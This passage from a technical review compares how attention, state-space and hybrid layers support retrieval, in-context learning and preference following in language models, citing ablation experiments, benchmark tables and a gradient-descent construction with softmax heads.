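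Another of their experiments suggests that the recurrent layers do contribute. When they disabled attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt and restored it for the answer, accuracy was 68.8 percent, higher than the intact model's 50.3. During reading, only the recurrent layers and their short convolutions could have combined information from different tokens. When they left attention intact during reading but blocked it from using the target sentence during generation, accuracy was 3.7 percent. These results would fit a model whose recurrent layers can combine information from the prompt while attention selects what is relevant to the answer. However, disabling even a few of this model's attention heads in both phases reduced accuracy to about 20 percent, so the effect of altering attention during reading is hard to predict.

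Bick and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention and put attention into an SSM. They built a new Llamba-8B by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer. It scored 64 percent on knowledge, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time, with no further training. Most swaps had little effect on MMLU accuracy or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50 percent. Replacing just one SSM head in that layer with the original attention head raised accuracy to 44 percent, and replacing a second produced the rest of the gain.

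This locates a large part of the deficit in two heads. But the layers were trained separately and never adapted to one another, so the result doesn't show that an SSM needs attention for MMLU. The finished Llamba-8B, whose developers trained all its layers together, scores 60.7 percent without attention. Most of the gap between 33 and 67 percent therefore comes from the layer-by-layer training.

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) turned the idea into a method for building hybrids. They ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by their effect on the dictionary task, kept the highest-ranked heads and trained SSM heads to replace the others.

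| Attention heads kept | Dictionary task | MMLU | Average on five retrieval-heavy tasks, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 40.3% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 42.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 43.0% | 95.8% |
| All 512, in the original model | 99.3% | 46.0% | 100% |

Performance on knowledge tasks was about the same in every version. Retrieval depended on the placement of the attention as well as the amount. A hybrid that kept all 96 heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 reached 82.1 percent of the original's retrieval average, while one with the same number in layers 4, 9 and 14 reached 95.5 percent.

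MMLU accuracy rose by only 3 points between zero and ten heads, although dictionary lookup went from rarely succeeding to almost never failing. This suggests that MMLU is not purely a retrieval test. In this smaller model, finding the right letter seems to have been only a small part of what made the questions hard.

Attention heads did most of the retrieval in this hybrid, but the SSM heads also contributed. With 20 attention heads, Bick and colleagues could shrink the SSM state from 64 to 8 entries per channel and keep 90 percent of the original model's average retrieval score, but only 81 percent with 4 entries. When they disabled each head in turn, accuracy on the dictionary task dropped below 70 percent for 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 SSM heads.

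### In-context learning with and without attention

Learning from examples involves more than finding a letter or a dictionary entry, and Bick and colleagues leave the wider role of gather and aggregate heads open. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested ICL directly in seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three are transformers, two (Mamba-1.4B and Mamba2-1.3B) have no attention, and two are hybrids. Zamba2-1.2B has 6 attention layers spread among 37 Mamba-2 layers, while every layer of Hymba-1.5B runs 25 attention heads and a Mamba block in parallel and averages their outputs.

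The tasks fall into two groups. In the 17 knowledge-retrieval datasets, the examples show what kind of fact or word form the model should supply, such as capitals, translations or past tenses. In the 16 context-understanding datasets, the model classifies a passage, for instance as hate speech or as supporting a claim.

In a third test, they consistently swapped the labels in the context tasks, so that "hate" might mean harmless text in both the examples and the correct answers. A model can then succeed only by learning the new meaning from the prompt. The scores below are macro-F1, from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 averages performance over the possible labels. Each cell gives the score with no examples and with 16.

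| Model | Knowledge retrieval | Context understanding | Context understanding, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.8 → 68.0 | 33.8 → 48.6 | 37.7 → 40.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.1 → 69.6 | 27.7 → 38.1 | 38.5 → 44.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24.2 → 72.7 | 28.7 → 37.9 | 35.6 → 43.6 |
| Hymba-1.5B | 23.1 → 60.4 | 32.9 → 39.6 | 34.6 → 42.3 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 25.0 → 62.6 | 34.5 → 35.0 | 34.4 → 40.9 |
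| Mamba-1.4B | 13.9 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 36.4 | 35.2 → 42.4 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 20.5 → 60.7 | 34.1 → 34.5 | 35.8 → 40.3 |

On knowledge retrieval, the examples greatly helped every model, and the two models without attention did about as well as the hybrids. On context understanding, Zamba2 and Mamba-2 seemed to learn almost nothing. But when the labels were swapped, Zamba2 gained 6.5 points and Mamba-2 gained 4.5, so both could evidently learn a new meaning for a label from its use in the prompt.

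The low context scores limit what we can conclude about architecture. Without examples, most of the models scored higher against the swapped labels than against the true ones, so they had little ability to do these tasks to begin with.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models with wrong answers in the examples. With half of 16 examples wrong, Mamba's score on knowledge retrieval fell only from 62.4 to 58.8, and with all of them wrong it fell to 20.9. The transformers followed the same pattern. All three architectures apparently infer the task from the majority of the examples.

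### Function vectors in Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids

Similar behaviour could still come from different mechanisms, so Wang and colleagues looked for function vectors in six of the models (all but Gemma). They scored heads using the method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which measures how far a head's average output restores correct answers to a prompt with scrambled examples. They treated each SSM head like an attention head.

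They then intervened on the top 2 to 20 percent of heads in two ways. In steering, they gave the model a query without any examples and added the head's average output for the task, $\bar a^{\,t}$, at the last token:

$$a' = a + \bar a^{\,t}.$$

If the head carries a function vector, the model should now perform the task as if it had seen examples. In mean ablation, they gave the model examples and replaced the head's output with its average over a range of tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did. For comparison, they did the same to random heads outside the top 20 percent.

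In the hybrid models, steering the attention heads greatly improved accuracy on knowledge retrieval, while steering the Mamba heads added little. This was true whether the model alternated attention and Mamba or ran them in parallel.

The Mamba blocks in Hymba still matter. Steering the attention heads alone had less effect than steering them together with the Mamba blocks. In a separate experiment that ablated single heads on knowledge retrieval, ablating the Mamba block in the first layer consistently caused the largest drop in performance. That block may be preparing the token vectors for all later layers, in which case we can infer little about function vectors from its importance.

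In the original Mamba, steering improved accuracy and ablation reduced it, so function vectors don't require attention. Steering hardly changed Mamba-2's accuracy, but ablating its top heads reduced accuracy about as much as in the other models. Wang and colleagues infer that Mamba-2 learns from examples in some other way, and suggest that its heads are too small to hold a description of the task on their own.

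The size of the heads may also have distorted the comparison. Wang and colleagues treated each Mamba layer as one head, although each channel is a separate head in the matrix view. Mamba-1.4B has 48 layers, so the top 4 percent of its "heads" is one layer. A head in Mamba-2 is a small fraction of a layer. Steering Mamba therefore adds a task's average output to a whole layer at once, while steering Mamba-2 adds it to many small heads, each selected by its individual score. If Mamba-2 spreads its task information across heads that are useless individually, this procedure could miss it. The weak response is evidence against strong function-vector heads in Mamba-2, but not against a function vector in its residual stream.

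On the context tasks, steering had smaller and less consistent effects in all the models. It made Qwen worse, and steering the Mamba heads lowered the accuracy of both hybrids. The two groups of tasks also relied on largely different heads. In every model except Hymba and Mamba, only 19 to 23 percent of the top fifth of heads for one group were also in the top fifth for the other. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 20 percent.

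This agrees with the experiments on transformers, in which induction heads mattered most for classification and function-vector heads mattered most for producing new answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test induction heads, so their results don't show whether copying labels also explains the context tasks in SSMs.

### Do SSMs retrieve in one layer or two?

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, first concluded that SSMs retrieve differently from transformers. They trained small models on associative recall with 32 pairs and one query. They then replaced the relevant key in the prompt with a wrong one, which nearly always made the model answer incorrectly. Next, they restored the vector entering the second layer at a single token to its value from the intact prompt.

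The token at which restoration works shows what the first layer has done. If it works at the value token, the first layer has attached the key to its value, and the second layer still has to find the pair. This is the induction mechanism. If it works at the query token, the first layer has already found the answer. The table gives the probability (%) of the right answer for the widest models.

| Architecture | Intact prompt | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
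|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is linear attention with the delta rule. Mamba and DeltaNet retrieved within their first layer, while softmax attention and Based used two layers.

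Bick and colleagues replied that pretrained SSMs use the same two-step scheme as transformers. In their view, the difference arose because Arora and colleagues had trained shallow models on artificial tasks.

A revised version of the study by Arora and colleagues has since removed much of the disagreement. They intervened inside Mamba's layer and found that it also works in two steps. The short convolution first combines the key with its value, and the recurrence then retrieves the pair. Koren and colleagues reduced a one-layer Mamba to this same combination of convolution and linear attention.

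In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the convolution put information about each key on the token after its value, which is the next key. In the sequence a, 1, b, 3, c, the vector at c would then carry the pair b and 3. A gather head similarly stores an answer option at the line break after it.

The remaining difference is whether the two steps share a layer, which probably depends on the distance between key and value. A four-token convolution can join a key to the value beside it but cannot span a long answer option. Arora and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which a random grammar generates the text and the distance between keys and values varies. Mamba still retrieved in one layer when it had its convolution. Without it, Mamba used two-layer induction and learned the task almost as well, and the widest model reached an answer probability of 93.4 percent. On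 ordinary recall, Mamba had failed completely without the convolution, although an earlier study had recovered much of that ability with a better learning rate. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer solution may explain what Bick and colleagues saw in large SSMs.

The evidence from large SSMs is thinner than the number of models suggests, because Llamba is not an independent case. The first stage of its training minimises the difference between its own mixing matrices and those of Llama,

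$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|M_{\text{Llama}} - M_{\text{Llamba}}\big\|_F ,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squared differences between all the entries are summed before taking the square root. A model trained to copy Llama's attention patterns should end up with similar heads in the same layers, 16 and 17, whether or not an SSM would develop them by itself. Falcon-Mamba is the only one of these SSMs that acquired the two steps without a transformer to imitate, and it kept a good part of its accuracy when either kind of head was missing.

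The models were also trained on different text, which could explain some of the differences between Mamba and Mamba-2, or between Falcon-Mamba and Llama. Wang and colleagues point out that even Qwen and Llama, which use similar attention layers, differ in where their function-vector heads are. Newer hybrids also combine layers in different ways. According to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), Qwen3.5 alternates softmax attention with layers based on the delta rule, and Falcon-H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel within each block. The roles that different layer types have in Zamba2 or Jamba may therefore not be the same in these models.

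## Full-size language models compared across architectures

Disabling attention heads in a trained model shows what that model relies on. To find out whether a large model could do without attention from the start, researchers have to train several large models with different architectures in the same way and compare them. This is expensive, so few such comparisons exist above a billion parameters.

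Ranking released models takes much less compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ten open models on the same tests. Qwen 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B are both transformers, but Qwen 3 scored 67.2 on mathematics and Olmo 3 scored 54.6. Qwen 3 had trained on six times as many tokens. Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention, scored 33.7. It had about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo 3, but it was trained on different text. It solved 0.1 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 37.5 percent of those in MBPP, a similar set, so a formatting problem may have lowered its HumanEval score.

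A fair comparison uses the same training text, number of tokens and number of parameters for every architecture, and tunes the training settings for each one separately. Few studies do all of this.

### Recall in ordinary text

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. It compared transformers with H3, Hyena and RWKV, which it analyses as combinations of convolutions and gating. The transformers had lower perplexity at every size, and most of the difference came from a small share of the tokens.

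Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted a token as calling for associative recall if it completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text, such as "Rice" in a second "Tim Rice". They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining recall tokens make up 6.4 percent of the text. The table gives perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

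| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV's loss on recall tokens was 0.66 nats higher than the transformer's. Averaged over the whole text, this adds

$$0.064 \times \ln\frac{3.82}{1.98} \approx 0.042 \text{ nats},$$

slightly more than RWKV's total deficit of 0.036. On all other tokens it was a little better than the transformer. Across the architectures, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute 82 percent of the gap to recall. Size did not make up for the weakness. A transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times as large.

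A convolutional model outperformed the transformer on the Pile after fewer than 10 percent of its layers were given a form of attention that looks up repeated pairs. The proposed explanation is that convolutions combine tokens with weights that don't depend on the text, which makes them inefficient at handling varying distances between a key and its value. This explanation doesn't necessarily apply to Mamba or the delta rule, because their updates do depend on the input.

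### Mamba and transformers with 8 billion parameters

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, tested Mamba at a much larger scale. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with a little over 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. They then trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. They used the same training settings for all the models within each group, after smaller tests suggested that Mamba and transformers need similar ones.

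The first score in the table is average accuracy on five common benchmarks, mostly about commonsense and elementary science. The MMLU columns give accuracy with zero and with five worked examples.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Five benchmarks | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 | 67.9 | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 | 68.1 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
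| Mamba-2 | 1.1 | 68.6 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 68.1 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Hybrid | 3.5 | 70.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the SSMs matched the transformer on the common benchmarks but did little better than guessing on MMLU. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the answer options and scored each answer by the probability of its text, all three models got between 38 and 40 percent with five examples. The SSMs had the knowledge but had trouble linking an answer to its letter. Bick and colleagues later traced that step to a few heads.

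Most of this deficit disappeared in the longer run, so it wasn't a permanent limit of the architecture. That run also used larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the extra tokens may not be the only reason for the improvement.

Examples still helped the transformer most. After 3.5 trillion tokens, five examples raised its MMLU accuracy by 4.4 points, the hybrid's by 2.1 and Mamba-2's by 1.5. (The study's text attributes the 1.5-point gain to the hybrid, but its table shows that it was Mamba-2's.) These gains are weak evidence about few-shot learning, because the examples in MMLU mostly show the format of the questions, and a model that already handles the format has less to gain.

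The Phonebook task depends much more directly on the prompt. The model reads a list of invented names and numbers, sees two example questions with answers, and has to give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right with lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text in its training. Both SSMs began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens didn't help. Their wrong answers usually had several digits in the right places.

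The size of the state can't explain these early mistakes. Mamba-2 has 56 layers, each with 8,192 channels and 128 state entries per channel, so its state holds about 59 million numbers. By the counting argument, storing 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 takes only about 9,000 bits. The SSMs also made mistakes when the prompt named the person before the list, even though they then had to keep only that person's number. The mistakes must come from what the models learned to store or how they read it back.

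The hybrid has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It outscored the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. After further training on long texts, it could answer Phonebook questions perfectly with lists of more than 150,000 tokens, so its four attention layers were evidently enough for exact copying.

Waleffe and colleagues describe this model as 7 percent attention because they include feed-forward layers in the total. Attention makes up one in seven of the layers that move information between tokens. Other teams usually count only those layers, so published percentages aren't always comparable.

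### How the share of attention affects prediction and recall

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, trained 72 models to separate the effect of the proportion of attention layers from the effect of the type of recurrent layer. The smaller models had 340 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The hybrids used six kinds of recurrent layer, with one softmax attention layer for every 3, 6, 12 or 24 recurrent layers.

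The language score below is the average accuracy on six benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. The recall score comes from RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding a hidden item in a long text.

| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Share of attention | Language score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0% | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| 24 | 4% | 0.476 | 0.338 |
| 12 | 8% | 0.478 | 0.340 |
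| 6 | 14% | 0.480 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.479 | 0.397 |

The language score barely changed, while recall rose by 55 percent between models with no attention layers and models with attention in a quarter of their layers. Much of that gain came with the first few attention layers added. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that recall nearly doubles between ratios of 24 to 1 and 3 to 1, but their table shows an increase of 17 percent.

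The transformer scored 0.423 on recall, so the hybrids with one-quarter attention came close on average. The study did not test any ratio between 3 to 1 and full attention, so the claim that recall levels off in that range is based on this one comparison.

The average also covers recurrent layers that behaved very differently. Gated DeltaNet, which adds decay to DeltaNet, scored 0.356 without any softmax attention and 0.436 when a quarter of the layers used it. With the same change, GLA rose from 0.144 to 0.332, still below Gated DeltaNet's score without attention. DeltaNet did worse with one attention layer in 13 than with one in 25, so some of the variation between neighbouring ratios is probably noise.

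Gated DeltaNet's best hybrid beat the transformer overall, but its retrieval results were mixed. It scored higher than the transformer on finding a single item (0.875 versus 0.559) but lower on questions about a text (0.300 versus 0.412).

Two later studies varied the share of attention in stronger hybrids, but reported mainly how well the models predicted text. *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared 16-layer models trained with the same amount of compute and measured their perplexity on text unlike most of the training data. Merrill and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and measured bits per byte (the base-2 loss for each byte of text) on mathematics, code and question answering. Lower is better in both columns.

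| Share of softmax attention | Kimi models, perplexity | Olmo models, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | not tested | 0.677 |
| 6% | 5.82 | not tested |
| 12.5% | 5.70 | 0.675 |
| 25% | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 50% | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 100% | 5.77 | 0.682 |

Both teams got their best result with 25% attention and found that 100% attention was worse than a hybrid. But the differences are small. Among Merrill and colleagues' models with 25% attention, minor changes to the recurrent layer shifted the score between 0.666 and 0.670, almost as much as switching to 50% attention did. They conclude that using a hybrid at all matters more than the exact ratio.

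*What Broke & Why* (2026) interprets the Kimi result at 12.5 percent attention as a loss of retrieval ability. The ratio experiment measured only perplexity, so it doesn't support that explanation. The evidence that recall suffers at this share comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who found only a slight drop in recall when attention was reduced from 25 to 14 percent.

The type of recurrent layer made a larger difference in Merrill and colleagues' Olmo experiments. With attention in a quarter of the layers, a Mamba-2 hybrid scored 0.698 and a Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 0.669, compared with 0.682 for the transformer (lower is better). Waleffe and colleagues, in contrast, found that a Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer. Their models were much larger, and the Olmo experiments used a slightly unusual version of Mamba-2 with added feed-forward layers. Short convolutions still helped in hybrid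 models. Removing them from Kimi Linear raised perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, as much as halving the share of attention did.

To estimate whether the hybrid's advantage would persist in larger models, Merrill and colleagues fitted the loss to the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference beyond the uncertainty of the fit. The hybrid therefore seems to learn more from the same text. The projected loss for a large training budget was less certain. At $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, they expect the hybrid's loss to be lower by 0.042 nats, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

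### Long prompts and learning from many examples

The main Kimi comparison used models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. The Kimi Team trained all of them on 1.4 trillion tokens. One had full attention in every layer, and the others had three recurrent layers for each attention layer. Kimi Linear's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, refines Gated DeltaNet by letting each channel decay at its own rate. Besides RULER, the tests included HELMET-ICL, in which a model learns to classify new items from many labelled examples. Prompts could be up to 128,000 tokens long.

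| Model | RULER | HELMET-ICL | Average of eight long-text scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 81.3 | 88.0 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 80.5 | 85.5 | 51.2 |
| Kimi Linear with rotary embeddings | 78.8 | 88.0 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 84.3 | 90.0 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear, in which three quarters of the mixing layers are recurrent, beat full attention by two points on HELMET-ICL, the most direct test of few-shot learning in these recent comparisons. So a mostly recurrent model can learn from many examples at least as well as a transformer trained on the same data.

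The advantage depends on how the attention layers handle position. With rotary embeddings, which Llama 2 uses, the hybrid lost its advantage on HELMET-ICL and scored below full attention on RULER. The released version has no positional embeddings in its attention layers and relies on the recurrent layers to track word order. The comparison therefore shows that a well-designed hybrid can match full attention, but it doesn't show that recurrence alone improves retrieval. Even the released version was behind full attention on three of the eight scores.

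Merrill and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid, had a similar advantage over Olmo 3 on long texts. On RULER with 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9, while the hybrid scored 76.9 with the same method for extending the context and 85.0 after the team removed its rotary embeddings. With 4,000 tokens, however, Olmo 3 scored 95.8, higher than the two versions of the hybrid, which scored 92.8 and 92.2.

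Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, and the rest have full attention. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers but replaces the others with Gated DeltaNet, which is recurrent. This makes it a comparison of recurrent layers with short-range attention, not with full attention.

The training data also differed. The hybrid used an improved data mix from a larger Olmo model and a different learning-rate schedule, according to Ai2's documentation for the model, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*. Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49 percent fewer tokens, but some of that reduction may come from the data. Their smaller experiments, which used the same data for every architecture, are better evidence that hybrids learn efficiently.

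### Laboratories' reasons for keeping or restoring attention

The Kimi Team kept a quarter of the attention layers because it regards retrieval from long texts as the main weakness of purely linear attention. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind Olmo, places an attention layer after every three recurrent ones because it thinks information could get stuck in a recurrent state of limited size if attention were rarer. In the smaller Olmo experiments, spreading the attention layers through the network worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle.

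The Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention with M2, released in October 2025, which uses softmax attention in every layer. Its earlier models had six or seven layers of lightning attention, a kind of linear attention with fixed decay, for every softmax layer. MiniMax (2025) explained at the time that alternatives that need less computation were not yet clearly better than full attention in a production system. VentureBeat reported that tests during M2's development had found that these alternatives weakened multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to connect several facts from a long text.

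The choice of recurrent layer may have contributed to this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat lightning attention as equivalent to RetNet, which also has fixed decay. In their experiments, RetNet hybrids had almost no recall, even when a quarter of their layers used softmax attention. Neither they nor MiniMax tested whether a different recurrent layer would have solved M2's problem, but the result suggests that attention layers can't always make up for a poor recurrent layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) offers a possible reason. In the hybrids it examines, softmax attention performs the lookup, but the linear layers help construct the query. If those layers lose the relevant information, the lookup may be for the wrong thing.

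By May 2026, MiniMax was preparing another change, this time to sparse attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a preview of it, and the community expected the company's M3 model to use it. Sparse attention reduces computation by having each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. Unlike a recurrent layer, it doesn't have to merge those tokens into one state.

Other laboratories have continued with hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, as repeating three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 still uses Kimi Delta Attention, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on its release. Nvidia's hybrids use Mamba-2 and a smaller share of attention layers, which Merrill and colleagues put at 8 percent in Nemotron-H and 15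 percent in the newer Nemotron 3 Nano.

These choices reflect what laboratories consider practical, including how fast a model runs and how much memory it needs. A model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer has a key-value cache about a quarter of the usual size. A laboratory might therefore choose a hybrid even if full attention were slightly more accurate.

### Models with no softmax attention

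Models without attention have done as well as transformers at ordinary prediction in some matched experiments. Merrill and colleagues' Gated DeltaNet model had fewer bits per byte than the transformer at all seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, although the parameter counts did not match exactly.

To see whether this parity extends to recall, *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examined the billion-parameter transformer, hybrid and Gated DeltaNet models from the same project, which had a matched data mix and training budget. The transformer and the purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet had roughly the same average loss, especially late in training. But on tokens that complete a five-token sequence already seen in the text, Gated DeltaNet's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than that of the transformer and the hybrid, which means the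 models with attention gave the correct token 11 to 22 percent more probability.

The recurrent model made up for this by predicting nouns, verbs and other content words better than the transformer when they did not repeat an earlier sequence. The hybrid predicted these words better still. Average loss combined these strengths and weaknesses, which made the recurrent model and the transformer look equivalent.

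Li and Merrill found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. The hybrid's advantage over the transformer was 0.038 nats on content words and 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of", but almost zero on long repeated sequences. In another test, the models read a prompt that gave attributes to two entities, then had to identify which one had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at some. Attention's clearest advantage is in exact copying. It isn't better at everything that depends on context, since this test also requires information from the prompt.

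The gap on repeated sequences isn't comparable to the 0.66 nats between RWKV and the transformer in 2023, though it looks much smaller. A five-token match makes the next token easier to predict than a two-token match does, and the models and texts were different. The best of Wang, Zhu and colleagues' models without softmax attention also had worse recall than the transformer, scoring below it on RULER.

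Few-shot learning is harder to judge because Li and Merrill measured text prediction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave no worked examples on their language benchmarks; and every model in the Kimi Team's large comparison used attention. The most relevant matched result is from the 2024 Mamba-2 model, which came within 1.4 points of the transformer on MMLU with five examples, but could not reliably look up a number in a phone book longer than about 500 tokens.

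## Following preferences given in the prompt

Few-shot prompts give a model correct answers to learn from. A prompt can also contain imperfect answers, each with a rating, as when a user rejects one draft and approves another. In-context preference following is the ability to use such ratings to produce a better-rated response. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct account of which parts of a transformer this ability needs.

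### Learning from rated responses

Wang, Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in self-correction, in which a language model answers a question, criticises its answer and tries again. In their task, which they call in-context alignment, the prompt contains a query $x$, several responses $y_i$ and a reward $r_i$ for each response. The model is never given the right answer, which is $W^{*}x$ for some hidden matrix $W^{*}$. The rewards can come from a person, a program that checks answers or the model itself, and they may be wrong.

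They compare the transformer with a standard way of learning from preferences. It starts from a guess $W$ and scores each response by its distance from the prediction $Wx$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses into a probability that the first is preferable:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}+e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}} .$$

Developers often use the same model when they train language models on human preferences. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to a ranking of $N$ responses. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all $N$, then the best of the rest, and so on:

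$$P(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_{\tau(k)}\|^2}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{-\|Wx-y_{\tau(j)}\|^2}},$$

where $\tau(k)$ is the response in $k$th place. If three responses are equally far from $Wx$, the factors are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. Learning consists of changing $W$ to lower the loss, $-\log P$, for the ranking in the prompt.

### Two responses and two softmax heads

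Suppose there are two responses, $y_1$ is the better one, and $x$ has length one. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ then changes the prediction by

$$\Delta W x = 2\eta\,\Big(y_1 - \sum_{j}\beta_j y_j\Big),$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model currently gives to the two responses. The prediction moves towards the preferred response and away from the weighted average of both.

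Two softmax heads can compute the two terms. The first head multiplies each reward by a large number and uses the result as the attention score, so nearly all the weight goes to the response with the highest reward. The second uses $-\|Wx-y_j\|^2$ as the score and returns the weighted average. The layer cannot change $W$, which is part of its own weights, so it shifts the responses instead:

$$y_i' = y_i - 2\eta\, y_1 + 2\eta \sum_j \beta_j y_j .$$

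Moving every response by $-\Delta Wx$ has the same effect on the distances as moving the prediction by $\Delta Wx$.

For example, let $x = 1$, $W = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and let the preferred response be 1 and the other $-1$. Both are at distance 1 from the prediction, so each has a probability of 0.50 and the loss is 0.693. The first head returns 1 and the second returns the average, which is 0, so $W$ becomes 0.2. The squared distances are now 0.64 and 1.44. The probability of the preferred response rises to 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.371. Inside the transformer, the prediction stays at 0 while the responses move to 0.8 and $-1.2$, which gives the same distances.

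More steps would eventually carry the prediction past the preferred response, because a single comparison shows which direction is better but not how far to go. In this example, the probability of the right preference is $1/(1+e^{-4W})$, which keeps rising after $W$ reaches 1.

Only a two-head attention layer appears in the theorem, but the construction also needs an earlier step, because the product of a query and a key doesn't directly give a squared distance. The proof therefore uses either a feed-forward layer that computes the distance beforehand, or positional information together with another attention layer.

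### Ranking many responses

With $N$ responses, the step has a term for each choice in the ranking except the last:

$$\Delta W x = 2\eta \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Big(y_{\tau(k)} - \sum_{j=k}^{N}\beta_j^{(k)} y_{\tau(j)}\Big),$$

where the weights $\beta_j^{(k)}$ cover only the responses still available at choice $k$. A softmax head can easily find the highest reward, but finding the second or fifth highest is harder. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore use one transformer block for each term.

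Each block has three heads. One retrieves the best remaining response, one averages all the remaining responses, and one retrieves the highest remaining reward, which the block subtracts from every token's reward. The head computes this reward as a softmax average, which is always slightly below the true maximum, so the subtraction leaves the best response with a small positive number and the others with negative ones. The feed-forward layer uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it acts only on the best response. It gives that response a very low reward and moves a working copy of it so far away that later averages exclude it. The next block can then find the second-best response in the same way.

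One step of gradient descent takes $N-1$ blocks, or 19 for 20 responses, and $K$ steps take $K(N-1)$. This version of the proof lets tokens attend to later tokens, which language models don't allow. But Wang, Wu and colleagues show that each token can take a similar step using only the responses up to its own position.

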